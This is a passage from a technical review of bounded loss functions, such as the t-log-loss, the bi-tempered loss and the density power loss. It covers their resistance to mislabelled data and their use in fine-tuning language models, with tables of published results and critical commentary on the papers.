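Its behaviour in training follows from its derivative with respect to the label's activation, a. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is −p^(α−1). Networks usually compute probabilities with the softmax function, exp(a) divided by the sum of such terms over all classes, for which the derivative of p with respect to a is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives −p^α(1 − p), so an example pulls the activation of its label upwards with strength p^α(1 − p):

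| Probability of the label | Log-loss | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.285 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.308 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.090 |

Suppose 40 percent of the labels are wrong, and a partly trained network gives the right labels probability 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.005. Under the log-loss, the wrong labels together contribute 13 times as much to the gradient as the right ones, because the network already fits the right ones well. With further training, the network mostly memorizes errors. At α = 0.7, the wrong labels contribute only a third as much as the right ones.

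The same factor slows the start of training. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 1/K, so the gradient from every label, right or wrong, is about K^α times smaller than under the log-loss. At α = 0.7, it is about 5 times smaller for ten classes, 25 times for a hundred and 126 times for a thousand.

A higher learning rate can make up for a uniformly weak pull, and the Adam optimizer adjusts its step size automatically, but neither can correct the balance between examples. At α = 0.7, a label with probability 0.4 pulls eight times as hard as one with probability 0.01, whereas under the log-loss it pulls less hard. Training therefore concentrates on examples whose labels the network already gives a moderate probability.

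The same function appears in other fields under other names. In terms of the log-loss r, the t-log-loss is (1 − e^(−αr))/α. Talak and colleagues' table of robust losses lists this formula twice, once as generalized cross-entropy and once, with c = 1/α, as the Welsch-Leclerc function from robotics and computer vision. Tyler Sypherd and colleagues studied it as the α-loss, with a parameter a such that α = 1 − 1/a. Setting a = 1 gives the log-loss, and an infinite a gives 1 − p. At a = 1/2 the loss is 1/p − 1, which for two classes is the exponential loss used by the boosting method AdaBoost. This loss penalizes improbable labels even more heavily than the log-loss does.

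### The bi-tempered loss

The two-temperature loss of 2017 combined the t-log-loss with heavy-tailed output probabilities. Amid and colleagues point out a flaw in its derivation. The Tsallis divergence contains the true probability of each label, which is unknown, and the 2017 derivation replaced it with 1. This made the loss improper. They started again from a Bregman divergence, built on a convex function whose slope is log_t. For a label c, the resulting loss is

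−log_t₁ p_c − (1 − Σ pᵢ^(2−t₁))/(2 − t₁)

With α = 1 − t₁, this loss equals the density power loss up to a constant, so it is proper. It is at most 1/α, which limits the effect of distant errors.

The other temperature, t₂, changes how the network turns activations into probabilities. As in t-logistic regression, each probability is exp_t₂(aᵢ − λ), where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If t₂ = t₁, the loss is convex in the activations, at least over a restricted range. Amid and colleagues choose t₂ above 1 and t₁ below 1, which makes the loss non-convex.

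The heavy tails have a large effect at t₂ = 4. With two classes whose activations differ by 5, softmax gives probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, while the heavy-tailed version gives 0.63 and 0.37. The larger probability reaches 0.99 only when the activations differ by more than 300,000. At t₂ = 1.2, a difference of 7.6 is enough, compared with 4.6 for softmax.

Flatter probabilities help with wrong labels near the boundary between classes. Under the log-loss with softmax, a correctly labelled point with an activation difference of 5 has only about 1 percent as much influence as a point on the boundary. The points near the boundary, including the mislabelled ones, therefore determine its shape almost alone. At t₂ = 4, the same correctly labelled point has 44 percent as much influence as a point on the boundary, so correct points farther away help keep the boundary in place.

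Amid and colleagues illustrated this with a small network on two-dimensional data. When the wrong labels were near the boundary, setting t₂ = 4 was enough to recover its shape. When they were far from it, setting t₁ = 0.2 was enough. When they were everywhere, both settings were necessary.

They also tested the loss on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The temperatures were 0.5 and 4 for MNIST and 0.8 and 1.2 for CIFAR-100. The table shows the percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

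| Wrong training labels | MNIST, log-loss | MNIST, bi-tempered | CIFAR-100, log-loss | CIFAR-100, bi-tempered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.40 | 99.24 | 74.03 | 75.30 |
| 10% | 98.96 | 99.13 | 69.94 | 73.30 |
| 20% | 98.70 | 99.02 | 66.39 | 70.69 |
| 30% | 98.50 | 98.62 | 63.00 | 67.45 |
| 40% | 97.64 | 98.56 | 53.17 | 62.55 |
| 50% | 96.13 | 97.69 | 52.96 | 57.80 |

On CIFAR-100 with 40 percent noise, the bi-tempered loss gained 9.4 points over the log-loss, about twice its gain at 30 or 50 percent. The log-loss result drops by ten points between 30 and 40 percent noise and then hardly at all, so an unlucky log-loss run at 40 percent may explain part of the larger gain. A gain of four or five points is probably more typical. On MNIST without noise, the bi-tempered loss was slightly worse than the log-loss.

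The large-scale test used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and already contains some wrong labels. With temperatures of 0.9 and 1.05, accuracy rose from 76.33 to 76.75 percent for ResNet-50, a standard image network, and from 71.33 to 71.62 percent for the smaller ResNet-18. These temperatures are close to 1, so the loss differs little from the log-loss.

### Choosing the temperatures

Amid and colleagues tuned the bi-tempered loss by searching a grid of temperatures, from 0.5 to 1 for t₁ and from 1 to 4 for t₂, and a set of learning rates. They tuned only the learning rate for the log-loss, which gives the bi-tempered loss a small advantage in the comparison. From each training run, they kept the version of the network with the highest accuracy on validation images that had as many wrong labels as the training images.

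Under uniform noise, the best network is still expected to have the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels, because the classification error, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is itself a symmetric loss. The noise does shrink the differences between networks. On CIFAR-100 with 40 percent noise, accuracies of 62.55 and 53.17 percent would be measured as about 37.7 and 32.1 percent. But if annotators systematically confuse two classes, a network that has learned the confusion will score better on noisy validation data, so a small set of carefully checked labels is worth having.

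### Which bounded losses resist wrong labels?

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, compare many bounded losses on the same networks. Theirs comes from the S-divergence, a family with two parameters, β and λ. For a label y, up to scale and a constant, it is

Σ pⱼ^(1+β) − ((1 + β)/B) p_y^B, where B = β − λ(1 − β)

If λ = 0, then B = β and this is the density power loss with α = β. If β = 0, the sum is always 1, which leaves the t-log-loss with α = −λ. Between these cases, negative values of λ make the exponent on the label's probability larger than in the density power loss.

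They trained simple networks for 250 epochs (passes through the data) on three image sets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives average percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Loss | Fashion-MNIST, no noise | Fashion-MNIST, 20% noise | Fashion-MNIST, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, no noise |
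|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 88.9 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Density power, α = 0.5 | 89.4 | 77.9 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Density power, α = 1 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 66.9 | 65.4 |
| t-log-loss, α = 0.5 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 77.3 | 67.1 |
| t-log-loss, α = 0.7 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 56.5 |
| t-log-loss, α = 0.8 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 19.4 |
| 1 − p | 79.4 | 79.1 | 74.9 | 10.0 |
| S-divergence, β = 0.1, λ = −0.8 | 87.6 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 64.9 |

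The density power loss hardly helped at 40 percent noise, while the t-log-loss with α = 0.7 lost less than two points. Both losses are bounded, but the density power loss is also proper, so its expected value is lowest when the network reports the noisy probabilities, 0.6 for the right label and 0.044 for each wrong one. At those values and α = 0.7, a wrong label still produces a gradient of magnitude 0.12 on its activation. The t-log-loss exaggerates the differences between probabilities, so each wrong label gets a probability of about 0.0002 and the gradient is only 0.002. A network trained with a proper loss therefore keeps responding to wrong labels and can memorize them over many epochs.

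The length of training matters at least as much as the choice of loss. Jana and Ghosh's network reached 64 percent accuracy on MNIST with 40 percent noise, using the density power loss at α = 0.5. In the earlier experiments by Amid and colleagues, the bi-tempered loss with the same α reached 98.6 percent, but even the log-loss reached 97.6 percent. Amid and colleagues used a convolutional network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and kept the version that did best on the validation data. Jana and Ghosh used a plain network and trained it for a fixed number of epochs.

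The expected training loss in Jana and Ghosh's method has its minimum at the true probabilities only if A = 1 + λ(1 − β) equals 1, which means λ = 0 or β = 1. They prove that the method recovers the true probabilities for every setting they allow, but their proof uses the S-divergence from the true probabilities, in which those probabilities are raised to the power A. Training uses labels of one and zero instead, and raising these to a positive power doesn't change them. At β = 0 and λ = −0.5, for example, the divergence is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, but the training loss is the improper t-log-loss. Amid and colleagues found essentially the same flaw in the loss of 2017. The flaw does not invalidate the experiments, in which the improper settings resisted wrong labels best.

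They also bound the damage from uniform noise. For the density power loss with ten classes, 40 percent noise and α = 0.7, the bound is about a third of the loss's range, compared with 8 percent for the t-log-loss, and this is consistent with the experiments.

On clean CIFAR-10 images (last column of the table), the t-log-loss loses less than a point of accuracy at α = 0.5, 11 points at α = 0.7 and nearly all of it at α = 0.8. The S-divergence with β = 0.1 and λ = −0.8 puts a similar exponent on the label (0.82) but loses only three points. This is probably because its sum over classes is smallest when the probabilities are equal, which may keep the network from becoming certain of a few classes early in training. Once the network had become certain, the t-log-loss would hardly correct it.

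With 40 percent noise on CIFAR-10, the same setting reached 49.4 percent, and a nearby setting with β = 0.05 reached 52.7 percent. These results list the t-log-loss with α = 0.7 twice, once under each of its names, and the two entries reached 45.2 and 55.3 percent with 10 percent noise. Two runs of the same loss differed by ten points, so small differences on CIFAR-10 are fairly unreliable. Jana and Ghosh recommend β up to 0.1 and λ between −1 and −0.5, with the final values chosen by cross-validation.

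### Altered inputs

An adversarial input is an image with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify it. Jana and Ghosh trained networks entirely on altered MNIST images, using four methods of attack, and tested them on both altered and ordinary images. The losses differed little. Under one strong attack, projected gradient descent, the log-loss reached 99.5 percent on altered images and 65.2 percent on ordinary ones. The best S-divergence settings reached 99.6 and 64.4 percent. (The paper's text reports 65.8 percent on ordinary images for β = 1, but its table gives 58.7.)

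For a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, the best setting raised accuracy on ordinary images from 90.7 to 92.4 percent. The altered images were made to fool a separate small network, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks that target the trained network itself.

The theory also gives weaker guarantees for outliers in the inputs than in the labels. Jana and Ghosh show that the weights in the influence function are bounded, but these weights multiply derivatives of the network, which can grow with the input if the network uses ReLU units.

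### Regression networks

The case for the density power loss is stronger in regression, where the assumed error distribution is usually too simple to account for outliers. Ghosh and Jana train regression networks by alternating between improving the weights with the estimated error spread σ fixed and finding the best σ with the weights fixed. They keep σ at or above a small positive limit, which prevents the collapse onto identical values.

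If each weight step lowers the loss by enough and each σ step is exact, no round can raise the loss, and every limit point is stationary. A plain gradient step of suitable size lowers the loss by enough. The experiments used Adam on small random batches, and the paper leaves the full proof for that case to later work. For symmetric error distributions, the weight and σ steps also barely affect each other near the solution.

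Because different weights can give the same predictions, Ghosh and Jana also calculate influence on the predictions. For any positive α, a wrong output has bounded influence on the weights, on σ and on the predictions. The influence of extreme inputs is bounded only if the network's derivatives stay bounded. Under the log-loss, the influence of a wrong output on σ is never bounded. Its influence on the predictions is bounded only if the assumed errors have exponential tails, as in the Laplace distribution.

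One of their simulations fitted a network with 10,351 parameters to 800 observations of a rapidly oscillating curve. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, except for the outliers, whose errors were centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data, in thousandths. Even a perfect fit would score 10 on this scale.

| Method | No outliers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
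|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12.6 | 70.2 | 201.3 | 410.2 |
| Density power, α = 0.1 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 115.6 | 314.8 |
| Density power, α = 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| Density power, α = 1 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Huber | 13.1 | 14.9 | 24.3 | 66.7 |
| Biweight | 13.2 | 13.0 | 13.7 | 18.1 |

At α = 0.3, the network keeps nearly all its accuracy with 30 percent outliers and does 4 percent worse on clean data. At α = 1, it does 30 percent worse on clean data. At α = 0.1, 20 percent outliers raise the error ninefold, even though the proven breakdown point is 50 percent for every positive α. The proof covers outliers that move ever farther away, whereas these are at a moderate distance.

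Ghosh and Jana also predicted aircraft-wing noise, concrete strength and Boston house prices. With the best α for each data set (0.3, 0.5 and 0.3), the cross-validated error was 22, 22 and 16 percent lower than with squared error. The biweight was almost as good on the noise data.

These errors leave out the worst 20 percent of predictions, and α was chosen using the same measure. This favors a loss that limits the penalty for hard cases. If some of the omitted cases are genuine, such as unusually expensive houses, the measure excludes the mistakes that a bounded loss is likely to make.

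### Consistency when the best parameters are not unique

Classical proofs show that an estimate approaches the one true parameter value as the amount of data grows. A neural network has no single true value, because swapping two hidden units and their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. The units in a layer of 128 can be arranged in about 10²¹⁵ ways.

Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, prove consistency for the whole set of best parameters instead. As the number of independent observations grows, the distance from the trained parameters to this set goes to zero with probability 1. The predictions converge even though the parameters may keep moving within the set.

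The proof assumes that the loss is continuous in the parameters, that a quantity with a finite average bounds it for all parameter values, and that the parameters lie in a closed and bounded region. The average loss on the sample then approaches the expected loss uniformly over that region as the sample grows, so its minimizers approach those of the expected loss. Majumdar and colleagues verify the conditions for standard, convolutional and transformer networks with two classes. Transformers need no assumption about the size of the inputs, because they rescale their internal values in every layer.

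The main theorem is stated for the log-loss. The argument extends easily to bounded losses, which automatically meet the second condition, but training then approaches the set of minimizers of the expected training loss. These minimizers give the true probabilities only if the loss is proper and the labels are right. The theorem also assumes that training finds a global minimum and that the network stays the same size as the data grow, so it does not address memorization.

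### When the improbable examples are correct

A network at first gives a low probability to the correct label of an unusual example, just as it does to a wrong label. Junhyun Nam and colleagues used this in *Learning from Failure* (2020). In one of their data sets, nearly all images of a digit are in the colour assigned to that digit, so a network can do well by using colour alone. The few images in other colours are correctly labelled, but their colour suggests the wrong digit.

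Suppose a network has learned the shortcut and gives the correct label probability 0.95 on typical images, which make up 95 percent of the data, and 0.005 on the unusual 5 percent. Under the log-loss, the two groups pull about equally hard in total, so training on the unusual images can still lead the network to use shape. At α = 0.7, the unusual images together pull only 1/38 as hard as the typical ones, so they can barely correct the shortcut.

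Nam and colleagues trained one network with generalized cross-entropy so that it would rely on a shortcut in the images, and a second network that gave extra weight to the examples the first one found difficult. The second network did better on images where the shortcut fails. In data with many wrong labels, the same method would give extra weight to the mislabeled examples.

The most serious objection to bounded losses for classifiers is that they can neglect rare classes and unusual groups. Average accuracy can hide this because these examples are few. Accuracy should therefore be measured separately for these classes and groups, using labels that someone has checked.

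### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy for the slow start is to begin training with the log-loss, which has a large gradient for improbable labels, and move to a larger α once the network has learned the common patterns. Amid and colleagues mention plans for such a schedule for their temperatures. Talak and colleagues' algorithm alternates between training on a weighted loss and updating the weights, which it treats as probabilities that each example is good. It also adjusts the loss's parameter during training. In one test it reconstructed a three-dimensional scene from images in which 80 percent of the pixels were corrupted.

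If training switches from the log-loss to a bounded loss too late, the network has already memorized wrong labels, but if it switches too early, correct examples that take long to learn lose their influence before the network has learned them. Scheduling the switch therefore helps more with underfitting than with minority examples.

In 2020, Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed normalized losses, which divide the loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all labels. This makes any loss symmetric and therefore tolerant of uniform noise, but it also weakens the pull towards the label. For a new network with 100 classes, the pull is about 0.002 with the normalized log-loss, compared with 0.99 with the ordinary log-loss and 0.039 with the t-log-loss at α = 0.7. Ma and colleagues found that networks trained with normalized losses alone underfit, so they added a second loss that lowers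 the probabilities of the other classes.

Label cleaning changes the data instead of the loss. A trained network flags examples with labels to which it assigns low probability, preferably examples it was not trained on, and people check them. They can correct wrong labels and keep unusual but correct ones. Checking takes time, and a network that has learned a shortcut will flag many correctly labeled examples. But even a partial check gives an estimate of the share of wrong labels, which is needed to choose α.

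## 2020 to 2026: language models and improbable tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. It is therefore a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, and every token of the training text is a label. Developers first train the model on a huge general collection of text, then usually continue with a much smaller set of example questions and answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The standard loss for this stage is −log p, summed over the tokens of the answers.

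Most tokens are easy to predict, so a few hard ones can dominate an update. The log-loss pushes up the activation of a token with probability p with strength 1 − p. Suppose a model gives 99 tokens of an answer probability 0.98 and one token probability 0.001. The combined strength is 1.98 for the 99 tokens and about 1.00 for the single improbable one, or about half as much.

A token that the model finds improbable may be a mistake, but it may also be an arbitrary choice of words. A solution can open with "Let", "We" or "First". If the model gives the author's choice a probability of 0.1, the gradient of the log-loss with respect to that token's logit has magnitude 0.9, although the prediction may have been reasonable. With enough examples these gradients cancel out, because other authors choose other openings, but a fine-tuning set may be too small for that. The improbable token may also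 carry the fact that the answer was meant to teach.

### Dropping whole examples

In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) looked for the source of invented facts in model-written news headlines. They read 300 human-written headlines from the training data and found that 35 percent contained facts missing from the text the model would see. For example, one headline said that Microsoft would release an upgrade on Thursday, but the text did not mention the day. A model can match such headlines only by guessing the missing facts. These headlines had an average log-loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and made up more than 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40.

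Loss truncation removes the examples with the highest loss during training:

1. Train on all the data with the log-loss for a while, because losses say little about quality at the start.
2. Keep a running estimate of the loss that a share c of recent examples exceeds.
3. Skip every example above that level.

Like Tukey's biweight, this gives the worst-fitting observations no weight, but it always removes the same share of the data, even if all the data are good.

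The table shows human and statistical ratings of the results. The combined score measures how hard it is to tell the model's headlines from human ones. "Selection" means sampling many headlines and choosing at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Beam search is a standard way to look for the most probable headline.

| Method | Quality | Diversity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
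| Log-loss, beam search | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Loss truncation | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Loss truncation and selection | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Truncation improved quality but moderately reduced diversity. Raters also scored how much of each headline's content the article supported. Truncation with selection got 3.79, human headlines 3.63, beam search 3.51 and ordinary sampling from the log-loss model 2.96. Kang and Hashimoto did not report this rating for truncation alone, so selection may account for much of the gain.

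In the headline experiments, c, the fraction of examples removed, was 0.6. If about 35 percent of all headlines contained unsupported facts, more than two-fifths of the removed examples contained none. The theory does not support a value this high either. It bounds the squared total variation distance between the model and the data by half a Kullback-Leibler divergence plus 2c + c². At c = 0.6 the last two terms add up to 1.56, but the squared distance cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only if c is below about 0.41.

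### Training on p instead of log p

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at a bounded loss by comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. The log-loss has the same gradient if an answer that matches the reference earns a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it, and any other answer earns nothing. The reward therefore grows as the reference answer becomes less probable. Wu and colleagues multiply the reward by p, so that a matching answer always earns 1.

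In practice they multiply each token's log-loss by the token's current probability, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient. They call this dynamic fine-tuning. Since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, multiplying by p gives

−p × (gradient of log p) = −(gradient of p)

Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies the log-loss −log p by p and treats the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient, which is equivalent to minimizing −p. Apart from an additive constant, this is the t-log-loss at t = 0, or α = 1. The multiplier must be treated as a constant because minimizing −p log p directly would push every probability below 0.37 further down.

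Networks trained from scratch with the same loss learned poorly on difficult image data. The loss is more likely to work in fine-tuning because the model already gives most tokens a substantial probability.

Accuracy depends heavily on whether one observation is a token or a whole answer. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematical model, and averaged its accuracy over five sets of competition and textbook problems. The average rose from 15.9 percent before training to 31.6 percent when they treated each token as an observation, but was only 15.8 percent when they weighted by the probability of the whole answer. At an average probability of 0.8 per token, a 400-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁹, so weighting by it leaves almost no gradient.

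The log-loss reached 18.0 percent on the same data. It also did worse at all four learning rates tested, so a poor choice of learning rate does not explain the gap. With a more carefully prepared data set and three passes through it, the log-loss reached 29.2 percent and −p reached 38.2 percent.

### Comparing the losses across subjects

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested when this advantage holds, using eight main models and 27 benchmarks from seven domains. Its losses are t-log-losses with various values of α, and most of the experiments compare −log p with −p.

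They sorted tasks by how well the model could already predict the training text. Mathematics was the most predictable, followed by medicine. Puzzles that require reading words drawn with keyboard characters were the least predictable, and were probably absent from the models' earlier training. The table gives average accuracy in percent, or the percentage of exact matches for the puzzles.

| Task | Model | Average token probability before training | Score before training | −log p | −p |
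|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.80 | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0 | 35.20 | 0 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0 | 1.34 | 0 |

On the puzzles, training with −p gave worse results than no training. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered a score for the similarity between the model's answer and the correct one from 45 to 10, while training with the log-loss raised the score to 82.

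Two further tests followed the same pattern. A model specialised in code solved 77.8 percent of programming tasks after training with −p and 74.7 percent after training with the log-loss. In seven languages with little available text, including Wolof and Zulu, the log-loss gave better results in every comparison. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 16.1 percent with the log-loss and 11.5 percent with −p.

Li and colleagues also found that −p does better against the log-loss as models grow. After training on general instructions, the −p version won 41 percent of comparisons with the log-loss version at 3 billion parameters, 50 percent at 7 billion and 58 percent at 14 billion. Their appendix lists a learning rate 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and a smaller batch size, although they describe model size as the only thing that changed. These differences may account for some of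 the trend. In mathematics, the advantage of −p also grew with size, up to 32 billion parameters.

### Why the ranking reverses

As with image labels, the t-log-loss gives the logit of a token with probability p a gradient of size p^α(1 − p). The gradient for a token with probability 0.01 is about five times as large as for one with probability 0.8 under the log-loss, but only about a sixteenth as large under −p. Fine-tuning with −p therefore mostly reinforces tokens to which the model already assigns moderate probability.

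The model gives most tokens in mathematics a high probability, so a bounded loss still has many tokens to reinforce. But nearly all the tokens that matter in the puzzles are improbable. The gradient from a token with probability 0.01 is a hundred times smaller under the bounded loss than under the log-loss, so the few predictable tokens dominate the training. This probably explains why the answers to the puzzles got worse.

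The best α also differs between the two tasks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on mathematics rose as α increased to about 1, then stayed roughly level up to α = 10. For Qwen2.5-7B on the puzzles, α = 0.1 was the best value tested, and performance fell quickly as α approached 1.

To find out which tokens were responsible, Li and colleagues kept the log-loss but ignored tokens with a probability below 0.2. This amounts to capping each token's loss at 1.61, so it is another bounded loss.

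| Model | −log p, all tokens | −log p, tokens with p of at least 0.2 | −p, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

The cut-off does about as well as −p in mathematics, so the exact shape of the loss hardly matters there as long as improbable tokens have little influence. In a related test, the least probable tenth of the tokens caused most of the log-loss's disadvantage. Training on only the most probable tenth gave the best results, regardless of the loss.

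### Are the improbable tokens errors?

Li and colleagues conclude that in mathematics improbable tokens "act primarily as noise to the strong model". Their experiments show that training on these tokens lowers scores, which is a weaker claim. Nobody checked whether the tokens were wrong, and several results suggest that many were not.

Wu and colleagues found that the tokens that still had the lowest probabilities after training with the loss −p were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let". These tokens reflect choices of wording rather than mistakes, although a model has little to gain from copying them exactly.

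Wu and colleagues also trained a model on its own solutions, keeping only those with a correct final answer. These solutions should contain few errors and be in a style familiar to the model. Training with the log-loss still gave a score of only 24.0 percent, compared with 35.4 percent for −p.

A likely reason is that −p makes the model more certain. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the data contain them in exactly these proportions. Under the log-loss, the pulls on each token cancel out on average, but under −p the average pull is 0.11 upward on the first token and downward on the other two. Every t-log-loss exaggerates probabilities in this way, and at α = 1 the exaggeration continues until the most probable token has all the probability.

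Greater certainty helps in these tests because both studies sampled mathematics answers at temperature 1, drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities. If each token of a 400-token solution has a 0.2 percent chance of being an error that ruins the solution, 45 percent of solutions avoid such errors. If greater certainty reduces that chance to 0.05 percent, 82 percent avoid them, although the model has learned no more mathematics. For medicine and the puzzles, Li and colleagues used temperature 0, which always picks the most probable token, so greater certainty alone changes nothing. The large gains therefore appeared where greater certainty would raise scores by itself. Neither study reports the log-loss model's mathematics scores at a lower temperature. That test would need no new training and would be an easy way to separate the two explanations.

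The theory in *Beyond Log Likelihood* is not evidence that the improbable tokens were wrong either. It compares how quickly each loss improves the model at the very start of training, under strong simplifying assumptions. In the formula for a strong model, the terms for correctly labelled tokens favour the log-loss, and the terms that favour −p come mostly from wrongly labelled tokens. The theorem gets its result by assuming that a suitable share of the labels are wrong.

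Ignoring improbable tokens is harmful when they carry new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 31.24 to 36.62 percent after training with the log-loss but fell to 30.14 percent after training with −p.

Li and colleagues tested one case with known errors by adding wrong labels to OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model had 14 billion parameters and could already answer about 82 percent of the questions correctly.

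| Training labels | −log p | −p |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| With added errors | 27.0 | 91.6 |

Here −p clearly protected the model, but it is puzzling that accuracy fell so far under the log-loss. It fell to 27 percent, which is close to random guessing among four answers. Li and colleagues describe the added noise as small, though they do not give the share of wrong labels, and a small share of random errors should leave the right answer the most common one.

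This experiment also complicates their explanation in terms of the model's ability. They class the model as weak on the original data and strong on the noisy data, although the model and the questions are the same. The two datasets differ in whether the improbable labels are right.

### Adapting α to each token

If no single α suits both mathematics and puzzles, α could vary from token to token. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose dynamic entropy fine-tuning (DEFT), which sets α for each token to the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens. This sum is close to 1 when the model is almost certain of one token and close to 0 when it spreads its probability widely.

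Suppose the token in the data has probability 0.001. If the model gives another token 0.99, α is 0.98 and the token's weight, p^α, is about 0.001. If the model instead gives a thousand tokens 0.001 each, α is 0.001 and the weight is 0.99. The method thus nearly ignores tokens that contradict a confident prediction, but still trains on improbable tokens when the model spreads its probability over many options. This improves on using p alone as the weight, although training will still do little to correct a model that is confidently wrong.

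The comparison below includes entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), an earlier method that keeps the log-loss but reduces its weight when the model is confident.

| Task | Model | −log p | −p | EAFT | DEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.46 | 35.84 | 23.40 | 36.55 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.80 | 32.14 | 15.76 | 30.35 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50.21 | 49.77 | 51.18 | 52.00 |
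| Medicine | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 41.03 | 38.32 | 39.70 | 39.91 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0 | 47.66 | 42.97 |

DEFT performs about as well as −p in mathematics and avoids −p's failure on the puzzles, which makes it the safest choice in this table. In medicine, it beat the log-loss for two of the four models.

The puzzle results may be unreliable. The model trained with the log-loss solved 0.78 percent of the puzzles in this study and 35.20 percent in the study by Li and colleagues, although both studies started from the same model and used the same type of puzzle. The cause of this difference is unclear. If the higher figure is right, DEFT's advantage over the log-loss is about 8 percentage points instead of 42. Nearly all of the puzzle percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test used only 128 puzzles. With so few puzzles, chance alone could explain the difference between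 EAFT and DEFT, but not the gap between the two log-loss results.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version in which α depends only on the token's own probability:

α = (1 − √(1 − p))/(1 + √(1 − p))

With this formula, the weight p^α never falls below 0.88, so the loss is almost the same as the log-loss. Yet its reported score in mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 34.95 percent, over 11 points higher than the score with the log-loss. Such a small change is unlikely to have this effect, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

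Others are working on similar ideas. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), for example, also weights tokens by a combination of their probability and the model's uncertainty.

### Long reasoning traces

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers train smaller models on such traces from larger or more capable ones. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the two losses on simple, medium and complex traces. The simple traces averaged 426 tokens and came from NuminaMath, which Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues had both used for their main mathematical experiments. The medium traces averaged 1,337 tokens. The complex traces averaged 9,062 tokens and contained many words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark places where the writer doubts a step or tries another approach.

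The table shows average accuracy in percent on five sets of mathematical problems.

| Model | Simple, −log p | Simple, −p | Medium, −log p | Medium, −p | Complex, −log p | Complex, −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 46.4 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 21.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 23.3 |

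The −p loss does much better than the log-loss when models are trained on simple solutions, only slightly better on medium traces, and worse on complex ones. Every model does best when trained on complex traces with the log-loss. Switching to complex traces therefore improves results more than keeping the simple solutions and switching to −p.

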